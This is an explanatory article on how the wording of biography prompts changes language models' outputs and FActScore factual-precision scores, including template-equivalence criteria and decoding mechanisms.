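# How the wording of a biography request affects language model outputs and factuality scores

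## How biography requests are used to measure factual accuracy

Large language models often mix true and false statements in the same fluent paragraph. To measure how much of a model's writing is true, researchers commonly ask it for biographies. They put each name from a list of people into one fixed sentence, such as "Tell me a bio of [name]", and calculate the share of statements in each reply that a reference source supports. They use the average share as the model's factual accuracy score on the task.

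Other sentences would work as well as the fixed one. "Tell me a biography of" and "Give me a biography of" mean the same thing, but a language model computes its reply from the exact text of the request, so the two wordings can produce different biographies of the same person. Suppose a model scores 58% with the first and 54% with the second. (These numbers are invented; the real gap could be larger, smaller or nil.) Each score is the model's accuracy under one wording, and neither is a better measure of its accuracy in general. An evaluator who has tried only one wording cannot tell whether the other would have given the same result.

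A template is a request with a slot for the name. Two templates are equivalent if they ask for the same thing with the same requirements. "Give me a short biography of [name]" and "Give me a biography of [name]" are not equivalent, because the first limits length. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's outputs or scores change when the wording of a request changes but its meaning stays the same.

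### Why biographies

A single true-or-false verdict on a long text hides nearly all the detail about which parts are accurate. Grading each sentence is not much better, because one sentence can mix supported and unsupported information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, found this mix in about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. They instead graded individual pieces of information, using a kind of text in which most pieces are easy to check.

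Biographies are well suited to measuring factual accuracy because they consist largely of specific claims, such as a birth date or a film role, that a reader can look up. Wikipedia covers many people and is reasonably internally consistent, so it can serve as the one agreed source for checking these claims. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the scoring: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself.

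None of these three assumptions holds perfectly. Where two annotators checked the same biography, they agreed on about 91% of labels, and most of their disagreements were over debatable facts. For instance, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, but Fischer commercialised the metal detector and did not invent it. Unsupported facts are also not always false. When the researchers searched the whole web for 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of obscure people, they found support for 3. Equal weighting is perhaps the crudest assumption, since a person's nationality counts for as much as a minor prize.

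Biographies are also useful because their subjects range from famous to obscure. Min and colleagues sorted candidates into five bands, based on how often they appear in Wikipedia and how many views their pages get, and into four world regions. They then sampled evenly across the twenty groups. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. A model's average therefore depends heavily on the mix of names, and ChatGPT would have scored much higher on a list of celebrities than it did on the even mix.

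### From a reply to a score

FActScore begins by asking a model for a biography. For the human-graded part of the study, Min and colleagues sent "Tell me a bio of [name]" to each model for 183 people. They did not edit the replies, but they used a set of rules to remove abstentions, in which the model declines to give the biography.

InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, then proposed how to split each remaining reply into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the splits. One model-written sentence listing television shows in which the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared yielded eight atomic facts, including that she had appeared in ASAP, that ASAP is a television show, and what the letters stand for.

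A second group of annotators checked every fact against English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. In the Garcia sentence, Wikipedia supported the appearance in ASAP but not the appearances in two other programmes. The statements that those two programmes are television shows were marked irrelevant because they only elaborate on the unsupported claims. The published percentages add up only if irrelevant facts stay in the total, so these facts still lower the model's score.

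Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version in which an LLM judge (a language model that extracts, checks or grades another model's output) does the annotators' work using passages from Wikipedia. Later studies mostly rely on LLM judges, whose mistakes can shift a score.

In symbols, let $y$ be a reply, $A_y$ the list of atomic facts in it, and $C$ the chosen source. The factual precision of the reply is

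$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

where the bracketed term equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 otherwise. This is just the number of supported facts divided by the number of facts. For a model $M$ and a set of prompts $X$,

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\left[\, f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds} \,\right]$$

Here $M_x$ is the model's reply to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average, which runs only over prompts that the model answers.

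In a hypothetical example, a model is asked for biographies of three people. The first biography contains 20 atomic facts, of which Wikipedia supports 15, so its precision is 75%. The second contains 10, of which Wikipedia supports 3, so its precision is 30%. For the third person, the model outputs a statement that it has no reliable information. The FActScore is the average precision of the two biographies, 52.5%, with two of three requests answered.

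Pooling all the facts would give a different score, 18 out of 30, or 60%, because the longer biography would count for more. Lage and Ostermann (2025) describe the model's score as this pooled ratio in *OpenFActScore*, an open-source version of the method. Before comparing scores across studies, it helps to check which of the two each study computed.

The example also shows that abstaining can protect a model's score. Declining to write about the third person left the score unchanged, but if the model had written ten facts and got one right, the score would have dropped to 38.3%. A model can likewise raise its score by writing less and including only the safest facts. Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore measures precision and ignores recall, the share of what belongs in a biography that the reply includes. They illustrate this with a reply about Mary I of England that is accurate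 but never explains how she returned to the line of succession. They recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of atomic facts with every score.

### The 2023 results

The human-graded study covered InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. The final column below shows what each model would have scored if abstentions counted as zero. It is derived from the study's label counts and is not part of the standard score.

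| Model | Requests answered | Atomic facts per reply | FActScore | Score with abstentions as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 64.9% |

ChatGPT leads InstructGPT by 15.8 points on the standard score and by 7.7 points if abstentions count as zero, so about half of the lead depends on how one counts the people ChatGPT declined to write about. PerplexityAI's result surprised the researchers because the system could have scored close to 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page.

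Min and colleagues then used the automatic version to score biographies of 500 other people, written by twelve models and by humans. The models again differed a good deal in how often they answered and how many facts they gave. GPT-4 answered 88% of requests, with about 61 facts per answer, while Alpaca 65B, a model with openly available weights, answered every request, with about 17.

### Where current models stand

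OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025) reported error rates on the FActScore prompts, without web search, of 2.8% for GPT-5, 6.7% for GPT-4.1, 23.5% for o3 and 38.7% for o4-mini. GPT-5's implied accuracy of 97.2% is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's 58.3% because the two figures come from different procedures. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 listed the relevant claims in each reply, then used a web browser to mark each one as true, false or unsure. The open web supports more true statements than Wikipedia does. OpenAI's table also omits abstention rates and claim counts, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from saying less.

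In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked GPT-4o's biographies against Wikipedia, then checked whatever Wikipedia did not support against Google results. Precision was about 94.5% when they asked for 100 words and 90.5% when they asked for 500.

Small open models remain far behind. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 35.1% on 490 biographies, using web search results as evidence. When they checked claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead, precision fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote at length, so a score from these tests means little unless the evidence source is named.

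Small wording effects could matter more now that the top models' scores are closer together. In 2023 the three models' scores were 13 to 16 points apart, so a wording effect of two points could not have changed their order. In OpenAI's 2025 table, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini differ by 0.7 points, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 nano by 0.6. A two-point effect could change the order within either pair if it differed between the models.

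### The wording as a hidden constant

The formula for FActScore averages over a set of prompts $X$, which sounds as if it covered the various ways of asking for a biography. In the benchmark, the prompts in $X$ differ only in the name. Write $t$ for the template and $t(n)$ for the prompt it makes with the name $n$. The published number is then

$$\text{FActScore}(M, t) = \mathbb{E}_{n}\left[\, f(M_{t(n)}) \mid M_{t(n)} \text{ responds} \,\right]$$

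for one particular $t$, "Tell me a bio of [name]". The notation in the original definition has no $t$ in it, and so the dependence is easy to miss.

Going from 183 people to 500 gives a firmer estimate of how the model does with one wording of the request, but no information about how it does with any other. Min and colleagues spread the names over twenty groups because they expected fame and nationality to matter, but they used the same wording throughout. They also examine how much their estimates vary across subsets of these prompts, and they report no results for any other wording.

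Later work has mostly kept the same sentence. Zhao and colleagues used it in 2025, varying only a separate instruction about length. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it in *Factuality on Demand* with a test set of 183 people, and Amatya and colleagues used 495 of the FActScore prompts unchanged. *It's All Training* (2026) instead uses "What do you know about", while *Look Before You Leap* (2026) and *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) keep the sentence but surround it with instructions on length or caution.

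There is a reasonable case for keeping the wording fixed, since every model gets the same input and new results can be compared with old ones. However, a test with one template cannot show whether the ranking of models depends on the wording. If another template moved every model's score up or down by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and only the absolute scores would need a caveat. But the fixed wording might suit one model better than another, in which case the ranking could change with a different template.

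To measure the effect of wording, an evaluator has to separate it from variation that would occur anyway. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt sent twice can produce two different biographies with different scores. This variation is called sampling noise. If "Tell me a biography of" scores two points above "Give me a biography of" on one run of each, sampling noise alone might explain the difference.

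Greedy decoding removes randomness by always choosing the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt returns the same reply every time. Both Zhao et al. and Amatya et al. generated their biographies this way. But changing even one word of the prompt, such as "Tell" to "Give", changes the probabilities the model computes. If a different token becomes the most probable at any point in the reply, the rest of the biography can change too.

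## Writing templates that ask for the same thing

To test whether wording matters, an evaluator needs several templates that differ only in wording. Published studies are a natural source, since researchers have asked for biographies in various ways. Some of their requests are equivalent to "Tell me a bio of [name]", but others ask for something different, sometimes in ways that are easy to miss.

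### Wordings already in use

In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to flag unreliable claims in a model's output. Their typical prompt was "Give me a biography for [name]", which they also used in Chinese, Arabic and Russian. An illustration in the paper has "Tell me a bio of Madonna", so they seem to have treated the two wordings as interchangeable.

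In *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2026) asked about 77 people who do not exist, with names such as "Albert Einstan". Each name in their dataset, MulFactTrap, follows either "Tell me a bio of" or "Tell me a brief introduction of".

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) studied names that several people share. They used "Tell me a bio of [name]" only as a search query to fetch five Wikipedia passages. They then gave the language model a much longer prompt, which asked for an "accurate, engaging, and concise biography" based only on those passages, with citations.

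*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* precedes the familiar sentence with instructions to include only "facts you are confident are correct," to avoid padding the biography with guesses, and to write short sentences with one fact each. The prompt also includes a six-sentence biography of Albert Einstein as an example.

| Request | Used by | Difference from "Tell me a bio of [name]" |
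|---|---|---|
| "Tell me a bio of [name]" | Min and colleagues | None |
| "Give me a biography for [name]" | Fadeeva and colleagues | Verb, noun and preposition |
| "What do you know about [name]" | *It's All Training* | A question that does not mention a biography |
| "Tell me a brief introduction of [name]" | Zhang and colleagues | Noun, and a limit on length |
| "accurate, engaging, and concise biography" from search results | Chiang and Lee | Length, accuracy, style, sources and citations |
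| Instructions to be concise and leave out doubtful details, then "Tell me a bio of [name]" | *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* | Length, caution and sentence style, plus an example |

Comparing scores across these studies would not reveal the effect of wording, because the studies differ in too many other ways. In Fadeeva and colleagues' biographies, between 6% and 29% of the claims were wrong or unsupported, against about 42% for ChatGPT in the 2023 study. But Fadeeva and colleagues stopped each reply at 256 tokens, and they got their names by asking GPT-4 for the most famous people since 1900, which alone could explain the gap.

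### Changes of wording and changes of task

Several of the differences in the table change the wording of the request without adding a requirement. The verb (tell, give, write), the noun (bio, biography) or the preposition (of, for) can change. A command can also become a question, as in "Can you give me a biography of [name]?"

Other changes alter what counts as a good reply. An evaluator can spot them by imagining a reply that fully satisfies one request and asking whether it would also satisfy someone who had sent the other. The evaluator should then swap the requests and check again. A two-page life of Marie Curie is a good reply to "Give me a biography of Marie Curie" but a poor one to "Tell me a brief introduction of Marie Curie", so the two requests are not equivalent, even though a 100-word reply might satisfy both.

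A model can comply with a request for an "accurate" biography by leaving out every fact it is less sure of, which could raise its FActScore. This effect is easier to overlook, since nobody who asks for a biography wants false statements. The instructions in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* explicitly make this trade, so under them a biography with five safe facts is better than one with thirty facts of which three are guesses. Someone who had only asked for a bio might well prefer the longer one.

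Chiang and Lee's prompt changes the task further by requiring the model to work from the passages it receives. A model with no knowledge of a person could still write a fully supported biography by copying carefully from those passages.

Adding a description of the person also changes the task. Chiang and Lee's 500 names each belong to an average of 4.6 subjects in Wikipedia. One Dick Hanley was a swimmer and another was in American football. Changing "Tell me a bio of Dick Hanley" to "Tell me a bio of the swimmer Dick Hanley" specifies which one the user means.

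These prompts suited the studies that used them. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, for example, asks for one fact per sentence so that the claims can be separated without a second model. But it is a mistake to treat the resulting scores as scores for the plain request. MulFactTrap contains 77 names and 77 questions, so each name comes with only one of the two phrases, and a difference in score between two names could be due to the word "brief".

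Two prompts can end with the same sentence but set different tasks, so an evaluator should compare whole prompts, including any examples and any system message (standing instructions that come before the user's request).

### Borderline cases

"Bio" is short for "biography", but the words have different associations. English speakers often use "bio" for the few lines beneath a speaker's photograph, and "biography" for a book. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) discusses a similar pair, "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which mean the same thing only if the club is a nightclub. Neither "bio" nor "biography" sets a length in a message to a chatbot, and few people would expect a book. It seems reasonable to accept both words while monitoring the length of the replies.

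The evaluator has to judge from the requests alone whether they mean the same thing. It would be circular to conclude that the two nouns were not equivalent if "biography" turned out to produce longer replies. If different replies proved that two requests meant different things, no model could ever count as sensitive to wording.

"Who is [name]?" fails the check on replies because "A physicist who discovered radium" answers "Who is Marie Curie?" but is not a biography. The tense is also awkward, since most lists of names mix living and dead people, and neither "Who is" nor "Who was" fits every name.

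"What do you know about [name]?" is closer, because a full biography would be a good answer. But "very little" would also be a complete and honest answer, which could make abstention more likely. It would be safer to treat both questions as separate tasks.

"Give me a biography for [name]" could be misread as a request for text that the person can put on a website. That misreading is unlikely when the person is Madonna. The template is acceptable, though "of" avoids the ambiguity.

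### Drafting and checking the set

A person can write a dozen candidates for such a short request in a few minutes. A language model can supply more, but they need to be checked. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, used GPT-5.2 to rewrite benchmark questions. They instructed it to preserve the intent, constraints, numbers, entities and requirements, and to stay in the same language. Some rewrites still changed the meaning slightly. They added a second step in which a model compares each rewrite with the original. A rewrite passes only if it keeps the same intent, constraints and meaning and neither adds nor removes a requirement.

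For biography templates, an evaluator can turn those criteria into specific questions:

- Does the request call for an account of the person's life?
- Does it leave length, format and sources open, as the original does?
- Does it avoid any instruction about accuracy, caution or uncertainty?
- Does it identify the person by name alone?
- Is it in the same language?

A candidate that gets a "no" to any question is out.

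How much checking a model's drafts need depends on the model. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had several models paraphrase factual questions and used DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, to judge whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The small model Qwen2.5-3B kept the meaning 65% of the time and Qwen3-8B 99% of the time. But a high pass rate can mean that the paraphraser changed very little. Qwen3-8B passed largely by making near copies, averaging 0.48 on the paper's diversity scale, against 0.90 for Qwen2.5-3B. DeepSeek-V3 did well on both measures, at 96% and 0.88, though it was judging its own paraphrases.

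A request can also keep its meaning and still be unsuitable. Yu and colleagues suggested that their paraphraser use double negatives, archaic language and unusual word order to make questions harder. "Let it not be that you fail to furnish me with a biography of [name]" might meet every criterion above, but hardly anyone would type it. To test how ordinary variation in wording affects a score, the templates should be ones that ordinary users might send.

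People should make the final decision about whether two templates ask for the same thing. In Yu and colleagues' human check, at least three graduate students judged each of 500 question pairs, and the majority decided. The students saw only the questions, not the models' answers, which is right for the reason given earlier. Counting one paraphrase per question, they accepted 83%. Three LLM judges accepted between 84% and 87% on the full dataset. These similar rates do not show that people and models accepted the same pairs.

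Checking the templates by hand takes little time because each template is used for every name. Eight templates make 28 pairs, and three people could judge all of them in less than an hour. Comparing every pair is better than only comparing each template with the original, since two templates can each differ slightly from the original in opposite ways and so differ more from each other. The checkers should also see the templates filled in with several names, including those of living, dead and obscure people.

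The evaluator should then fix the set of templates before seeing any scores. Dropping a template because its score looks odd would make a model seem steadier than it is, while searching for templates that lead to errors would make it seem less steady. The two 2026 studies both select wordings by their results. Huang and colleagues want a stable ranking, so they discard the versions of a question under which a judge's preferences between models are most contradictory. Yu and colleagues want a hard test, so they train their paraphraser to find wordings that a model answers wrongly. Neither procedure would produce a fair sample for measuring how much a typical rewording matters.

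If an evaluator finds a real flaw in a template after scoring, they can report the results with and without that template.

### Why a similarity score is not enough

Researchers often check paraphrases automatically by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Researchers usually accept any pair of texts whose similarity is above some threshold, where a similarity of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

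*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had Claude 3 Opus write four variants of a prompt for grading model outputs, then compared them using both embedding similarity and human judgement. The average embedding similarity between the prompts was 0.93, well above the common threshold of 0.80. Three annotators also rated whether each pair of prompts required the same evaluation task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100.

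The paper treats the average rating of 76 as evidence of high equivalence, which is reasonable up to a point. The rating and the embedding score of 0.93 are on different scales, so the gap between them does not measure an error in the embeddings, but the rating leaves more room for doubt. The annotators may have had slight reservations about every pair, or they may have found most pairs equivalent and a few clearly different. An evaluator would need to know which, because one faulty template is enough to create a false wording effect.

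Similarity measures how close two texts are overall, but equivalence can depend on one word. In Wahle's example, deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice. Conversely, "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" give much the same advice without sharing a word.

Word overlap, a simpler measure, illustrates the problem in biography requests. It is the number of words two requests share divided by the number of distinct words across both, counting [name] as one word. "Give me a biography of [name]" and "Give me a brief biography of [name]" share six of seven words, an overlap of 86%. "Give me a biography of [name]" and "Write a biography of [name]" share four of seven, or 57%. The first pair has the higher overlap even though adding "brief" changes the task and replacing "Give me" with "Write" does not.

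Embeddings probably have a similar problem to word counts here. All the candidates are short requests for information about the same person, so even the unsuitable ones are likely to score high. A low score is a useful reason to recheck a candidate, but every candidate should still meet the written criteria, whatever its score.

### Which kinds of rewording matter most

There are too many acceptable templates to run them all, so it would help to know which kinds of change have the largest effects. *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 120 tasks from 24 families, including summarisation, question answering and sentiment analysis, with 200 examples per task. A specially trained version of GPT-3.5 rewrote each task's instructions in 26 ways, and the researchers ran the original and rewritten instructions on five open-weight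 models with 7 billion to 104 billion parameters.

They sorted the 26 changes into six groups. Four are easy to illustrate with biography requests or similar sentences:

- Vocabulary: "bio" becomes "biography".
- Syntax: a command becomes a question.
- Morphology: the form of a word changes, or one modal verb replaces another, as when "can" becomes "could".
- Discourse: direct speech becomes indirect speech.

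The other two groups were changes that combine vocabulary with syntax, and a miscellaneous group.

Vocabulary changes produced the largest median improvement, at 1.26%, followed by syntax changes at 1.19%. Possible losses were similar across the groups. Some individual results changed much more than these medians. On summarisation tasks, morphological changes raised the performance of Command R+, the largest model, by 23.6%, and lowered that of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B by about 16%. No type of change helped consistently across tasks. The safest approach for an evaluator is to include both vocabulary and syntax changes, without expecting either to change every model's score in the same direction.

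The researchers also checked whether the size of a rewrite predicted performance. They found no significant correlation with changes in length, word position or vocabulary, so larger rewrites did not tend to raise or lower scores. Larger rewrites could still have moved scores further in both directions, because gains and losses would cancel out in such a correlation. An evaluator therefore can't tell from this result whether swapping "tell" for "give" is safer than rewriting the whole sentence.

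Some of the rewrites would also fail the criteria for equivalent templates. In one successful example, "Determine how people feel about this text" became "Determine whether the sentiment expressed is positive, negative, or neutral". Only the second version lists the permitted answers. In another example, "should" became "must". Part of the measured benefit may therefore come from clearer instructions. Wahle also acknowledges, in a thesis that reprints the study, that the paraphrasing model sometimes made a different type of change from the one requested, which makes the comparison between groups less clear.

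The study's prompts also differed from biography requests because they contained task instructions followed by three to six examples, whereas "Tell me a bio of [name]" is a single short sentence. Changing one word alters a larger share of the short request, but there is also less in it to misunderstand. The percentages from the 120 tasks can't be used to predict how much a biography score will change.

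### A worked set

The table below applies the criteria to eight candidate templates. Each would go to the model with the same system message and settings, and with no examples.

| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me a bio of [name]." | Accept | Standard wording, which allows comparison with earlier studies |
| "Tell me a biography of [name]." | Accept | Changes only the noun, and neither noun sets a length |
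| "Give me a biography of [name]." | Accept | Changes only the verb from the previous template |
| "Write a biography of [name]." | Accept | "Write" may sound more formal, but adds no requirement |
| "Can you give me a biography of [name]?" | Accept | A polite request in the form of a question; nobody would want just "yes" |
| "Tell me a brief introduction of [name]." | Reject | Limits length, and an introduction can omit most of a life |
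| "Write an accurate biography of [name]." | Reject | Adds an instruction that could make the model leave out doubtful facts |
| "Who is [name]?" | Reject | One identifying phrase would be a complete answer |

The accepted templates let an evaluator trace a difference in scores to a particular change in wording. The first two differ only in the noun, and the second and third only in the verb. "Give me a biography of [name]" and "Can you give me a biography of [name]?" differ only in sentence form. If an evaluator compared only "Tell me a bio of [name]" and "Can you give me a biography of [name]?", any of the three changes could explain a gap in the scores.

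## How a change of wording alters a biography and its score

Replacing "Tell" with "Give" in a biography request slightly changes the probabilities of the next word. This can change the score if the model then writes a text with a different length, format or set of facts, or declines to answer.

### From one word to a different biography

A language model converts each token of the request into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. "Tell" and "Give" start as different lists, so the numbers for every later token differ a little too. After the last layer, the model gives each possible next token a score called a logit. The token with the highest logit has the highest probability.

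Under greedy decoding, a shift in the logits changes the reply only if a different token comes out on top. Suppose that under "Tell" the leading token is ahead of the runner-up by a gap $\Delta$. Switching to "Give" adds $\delta_1$ to the leader's logit and $\delta_2$ to the runner-up's. The runner-up overtakes if

$$\delta_2 - \delta_1 > \Delta$$

In an invented example, both replies begin "Marie Curie was a", and under "Tell" the next token is "Polish" with probability 42% and "physicist" with probability 38%. Their logits therefore differ by ln(42/38), or about 0.10. If "Give" raises the logit of "physicist" by 0.15 relative to that of "Polish", the probabilities become about 39% for "Polish" and 41% for "physicist", and greedy decoding picks "physicist" instead of "Polish". The model then computes every later token from a different text, so one reply might go on to Curie's childhood in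 Warsaw and the other to radioactivity.

Several recent studies produced flips like this without changing the prompt. Computers round numbers, and changing the rounding shifts the logits slightly. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts through the same models in two number formats. Between 49% and 100% of the greedy replies differed, depending on the model and task. On 100 maths problems given to the small model TinyLlama, 59 replies differed. The median gap between the top two tokens was about 0.00001 where those replies split, compared with about 5.9 at matched points in replies that agreed. In 24 of the 59 pairs, the replies also differed in length, by up to 236 tokens.

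Near-ties between the top two tokens are fairly common. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), the top two logits were within 0.25 of each other at 5.6% of positions for maths problems and at 10% to 11% for science questions. If biographies are similar, a 200-token reply has about 11 to 22 positions where a small shift in the logits could change the text. The same study compared ordinary greedy decoding with a faster method that checks four tokens at a time. Of 150 replies, 32% had diverged by the 64th token and 60% by the 128th, so longer replies have more chances to differ.

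A program that assigns a single label to a text is much more stable than one that generates text, because it makes only one choice, usually by a wide margin. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) attributes the larger changes in generated text to feedback, since each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. In its tests on three prompts, between 91 and 119 of the 128 generated tokens differed.

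The experiment closest to a biography test appears in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Its researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more splits followed. The replies differed because the server processes requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects how numbers are rounded in the model's calculations. When the researchers removed this dependence on batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. An evaluator who uses greedy decoding through an online service should therefore send each prompt more than once before attributing a difference to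 the wording.

Changing a word disturbs the calculation far more than rounding does, so I would be surprising if flips were rarer.

The changed word also stays in the model's input throughout the reply. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tested how much this matters by limiting how many tokens back attention could reach. When attention reached back only one token, a tiny disturbance never spread. When it reached far enough to include the disturbed prompt, the replies diverged after a delay. Two biographies can therefore match for several sentences and then diverge because the requests used different verbs.

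Different texts can get the same score. For example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct. Rounding shifts different replies in different directions, so most of its effect on an average over 500 people should cancel out. A change of template might do the same, or it might shift many replies in the same direction, such as towards more detail. Only a consistent shift produces a template effect that remains as the number of names grows.

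### What researchers have found inside models

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined how far apart two equivalent prompts are inside a model. They compared hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the hidden states for two prompts and $p(y)$ is the probability of a particular next token, then approximately

$$|\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0)| \le \|\nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

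The right-hand side is the distance between the two hidden states multiplied by how steeply the probability changes with the hidden state. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The steepness fell, but the product still rose.

Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which pulls pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. The two sets of distances are not fully comparable, because they scaled the classifier's lists of numbers to length 1, which limits any distance to 2. The language model's distances of 70 must therefore come from unscaled lists, and part of their growth may reflect larger numbers in those lists. A high upper limit on the difference in probability also does not mean that the actual difference is large.

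They therefore intervened on Qwen1.5-4B as it answered multiple-choice science questions. The log probability of the correct answer differed by 2.49 on average between equivalent prompts, a factor of about 12 in probability. When they copied the hidden state from one prompt's calculation into the other's, three-quarters of the way through the layers, the difference fell to 0.73, a factor of about 2. This locates much of the effect in the hidden states, although some reduction was bound to happen because copying makes the two calculations more alike.

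In nine of the eleven models, the choice of template also explained more of the variation in logits than the choice of question did. This result may not carry over to biography requests, because some of the templates ended in "Answer:" and others stopped after the last option. A letter such as "B" is a much more likely next token after "Answer:" than without it. "Tell me" and "Give me" do not differ in this way. In most of the models, replacing words with synonyms also changed the hidden states less than typing errors did.

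Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied how groups of words jointly affect a model's answer. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together suggest a beginner, which neither word does alone. They changed only details of the prompt template, such as capital letters and separators, and measured how much each group's contribution changed. When the model's answer changed, about half of the important contributions reversed direction. Even when the answer stayed the same, most contributions either reversed or changed in size by more than a factor of two.

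Across 50 open-weight models, larger models and those trained to follow instructions were generally less sensitive to wording than smaller and untuned ones. The main tests used multiple-choice questions, but a check with open-ended tasks and real paraphrases showed the same pattern. Current chatbots may therefore be less sensitive to wording than the models Liu and Chu studied, which had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

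Some evidence also suggests that rewording leaves much of a model's processing intact. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026), researchers fitted a mathematical description of the internal change that a question such as "What emotion does this text express?" produces. In most layers, descriptions fitted to reworded questions largely applied to the original question too. This is compatible with the other results if rewording preserves the model's representation of the task but shifts finer details that determine the choice between almost equally likely tokens. Nobody has tested that explanation on biographies.

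Tracing a particular error to its cause is even harder. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B received five wordings of the same counting instruction. It answered 14 to one, 8 to two others, and the correct 10 to the other two. Yet just before a late layer, the leading number in its hidden state was 10 for both the wording that produced 14 and one that produced 10. Yu and colleagues followed one factual question through a model and found that the later layers increasingly favoured the right answer under the original wording and a wrong one under a paraphrase. Paraphrases that caused errors were not noticeably longer or more complex than the others, and the researchers do not explain what makes a wording risky.

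### Different facts, or different claims about the same fact

A flipped token can change what a biography covers, how it phrases something, or what it states as true. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three corresponding kinds of uncertainty in a model's choice of the next word.

| Kind of uncertainty | Example of the choice | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Claim type and order | Whether to give a graduation year or a field of study | Changes which facts the scorer counts |
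| Surface form | Whether to write "art" or "painting" | Little direct effect, but later text can change |
| Claim | Whether the field was painting or sculpture | Can replace a supported fact with an unsupported one |

They designed a measure, claim-conditioned probability, that isolates the third kind. It divides the total probability of all words with the same meaning as the chosen one by that of all words that would make the same type of claim. Suppose that after "She studied" a model gives "painting" 30%, "art" 20%, "sculpture" 10% and "abroad" 40%. If the model chooses "painting", the measure counts "art" as the same claim and leaves out "abroad", which is about where she studied, not what. The result is (30 + 20) / (30 + 20 + 10), or 83%, whereas the 30% for "painting" alone would make the model look unsure.

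On hand-checked claims from biographies written by one model, Vicuna 13B, this measure distinguished false claims from true ones 78% of the time, compared with 67% for plain word probabilities. Much of a model's uncertainty about which word to use therefore has little to do with whether it will state something false.

Fadeeva and colleagues ignore claim type because leaving out a fact does not make the remaining facts less true. But the choice of facts matters a good deal for an average score. Suppose that "Tell me" produces ten facts, nine of them supported, and "Give me" produces the same ten plus two unsupported facts about the person's schooling. Precision falls from 90% to 75%, although the two replies don't contradict each other. If the second reply instead covers the same ten points but changes a correct birth year to a wrong one, precision falls only to 80%, even though the replies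 now contradict each other.

To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can match the facts in the two replies by subject, such as birth year or first job. Matched facts either agree or conflict, and the rest appear in only one reply. Two replies to the same prompt can also conflict, so the evaluator should compare the number of conflicts across templates with the number across repeated runs of one template.

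### Length

Equivalent templates that set no length may still lead a model to write more or less. Zhao and colleagues measured how length affects precision by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changing only the requested length, from around 100 to 500 words in steps of 100. Precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9% between the shortest and longest replies.

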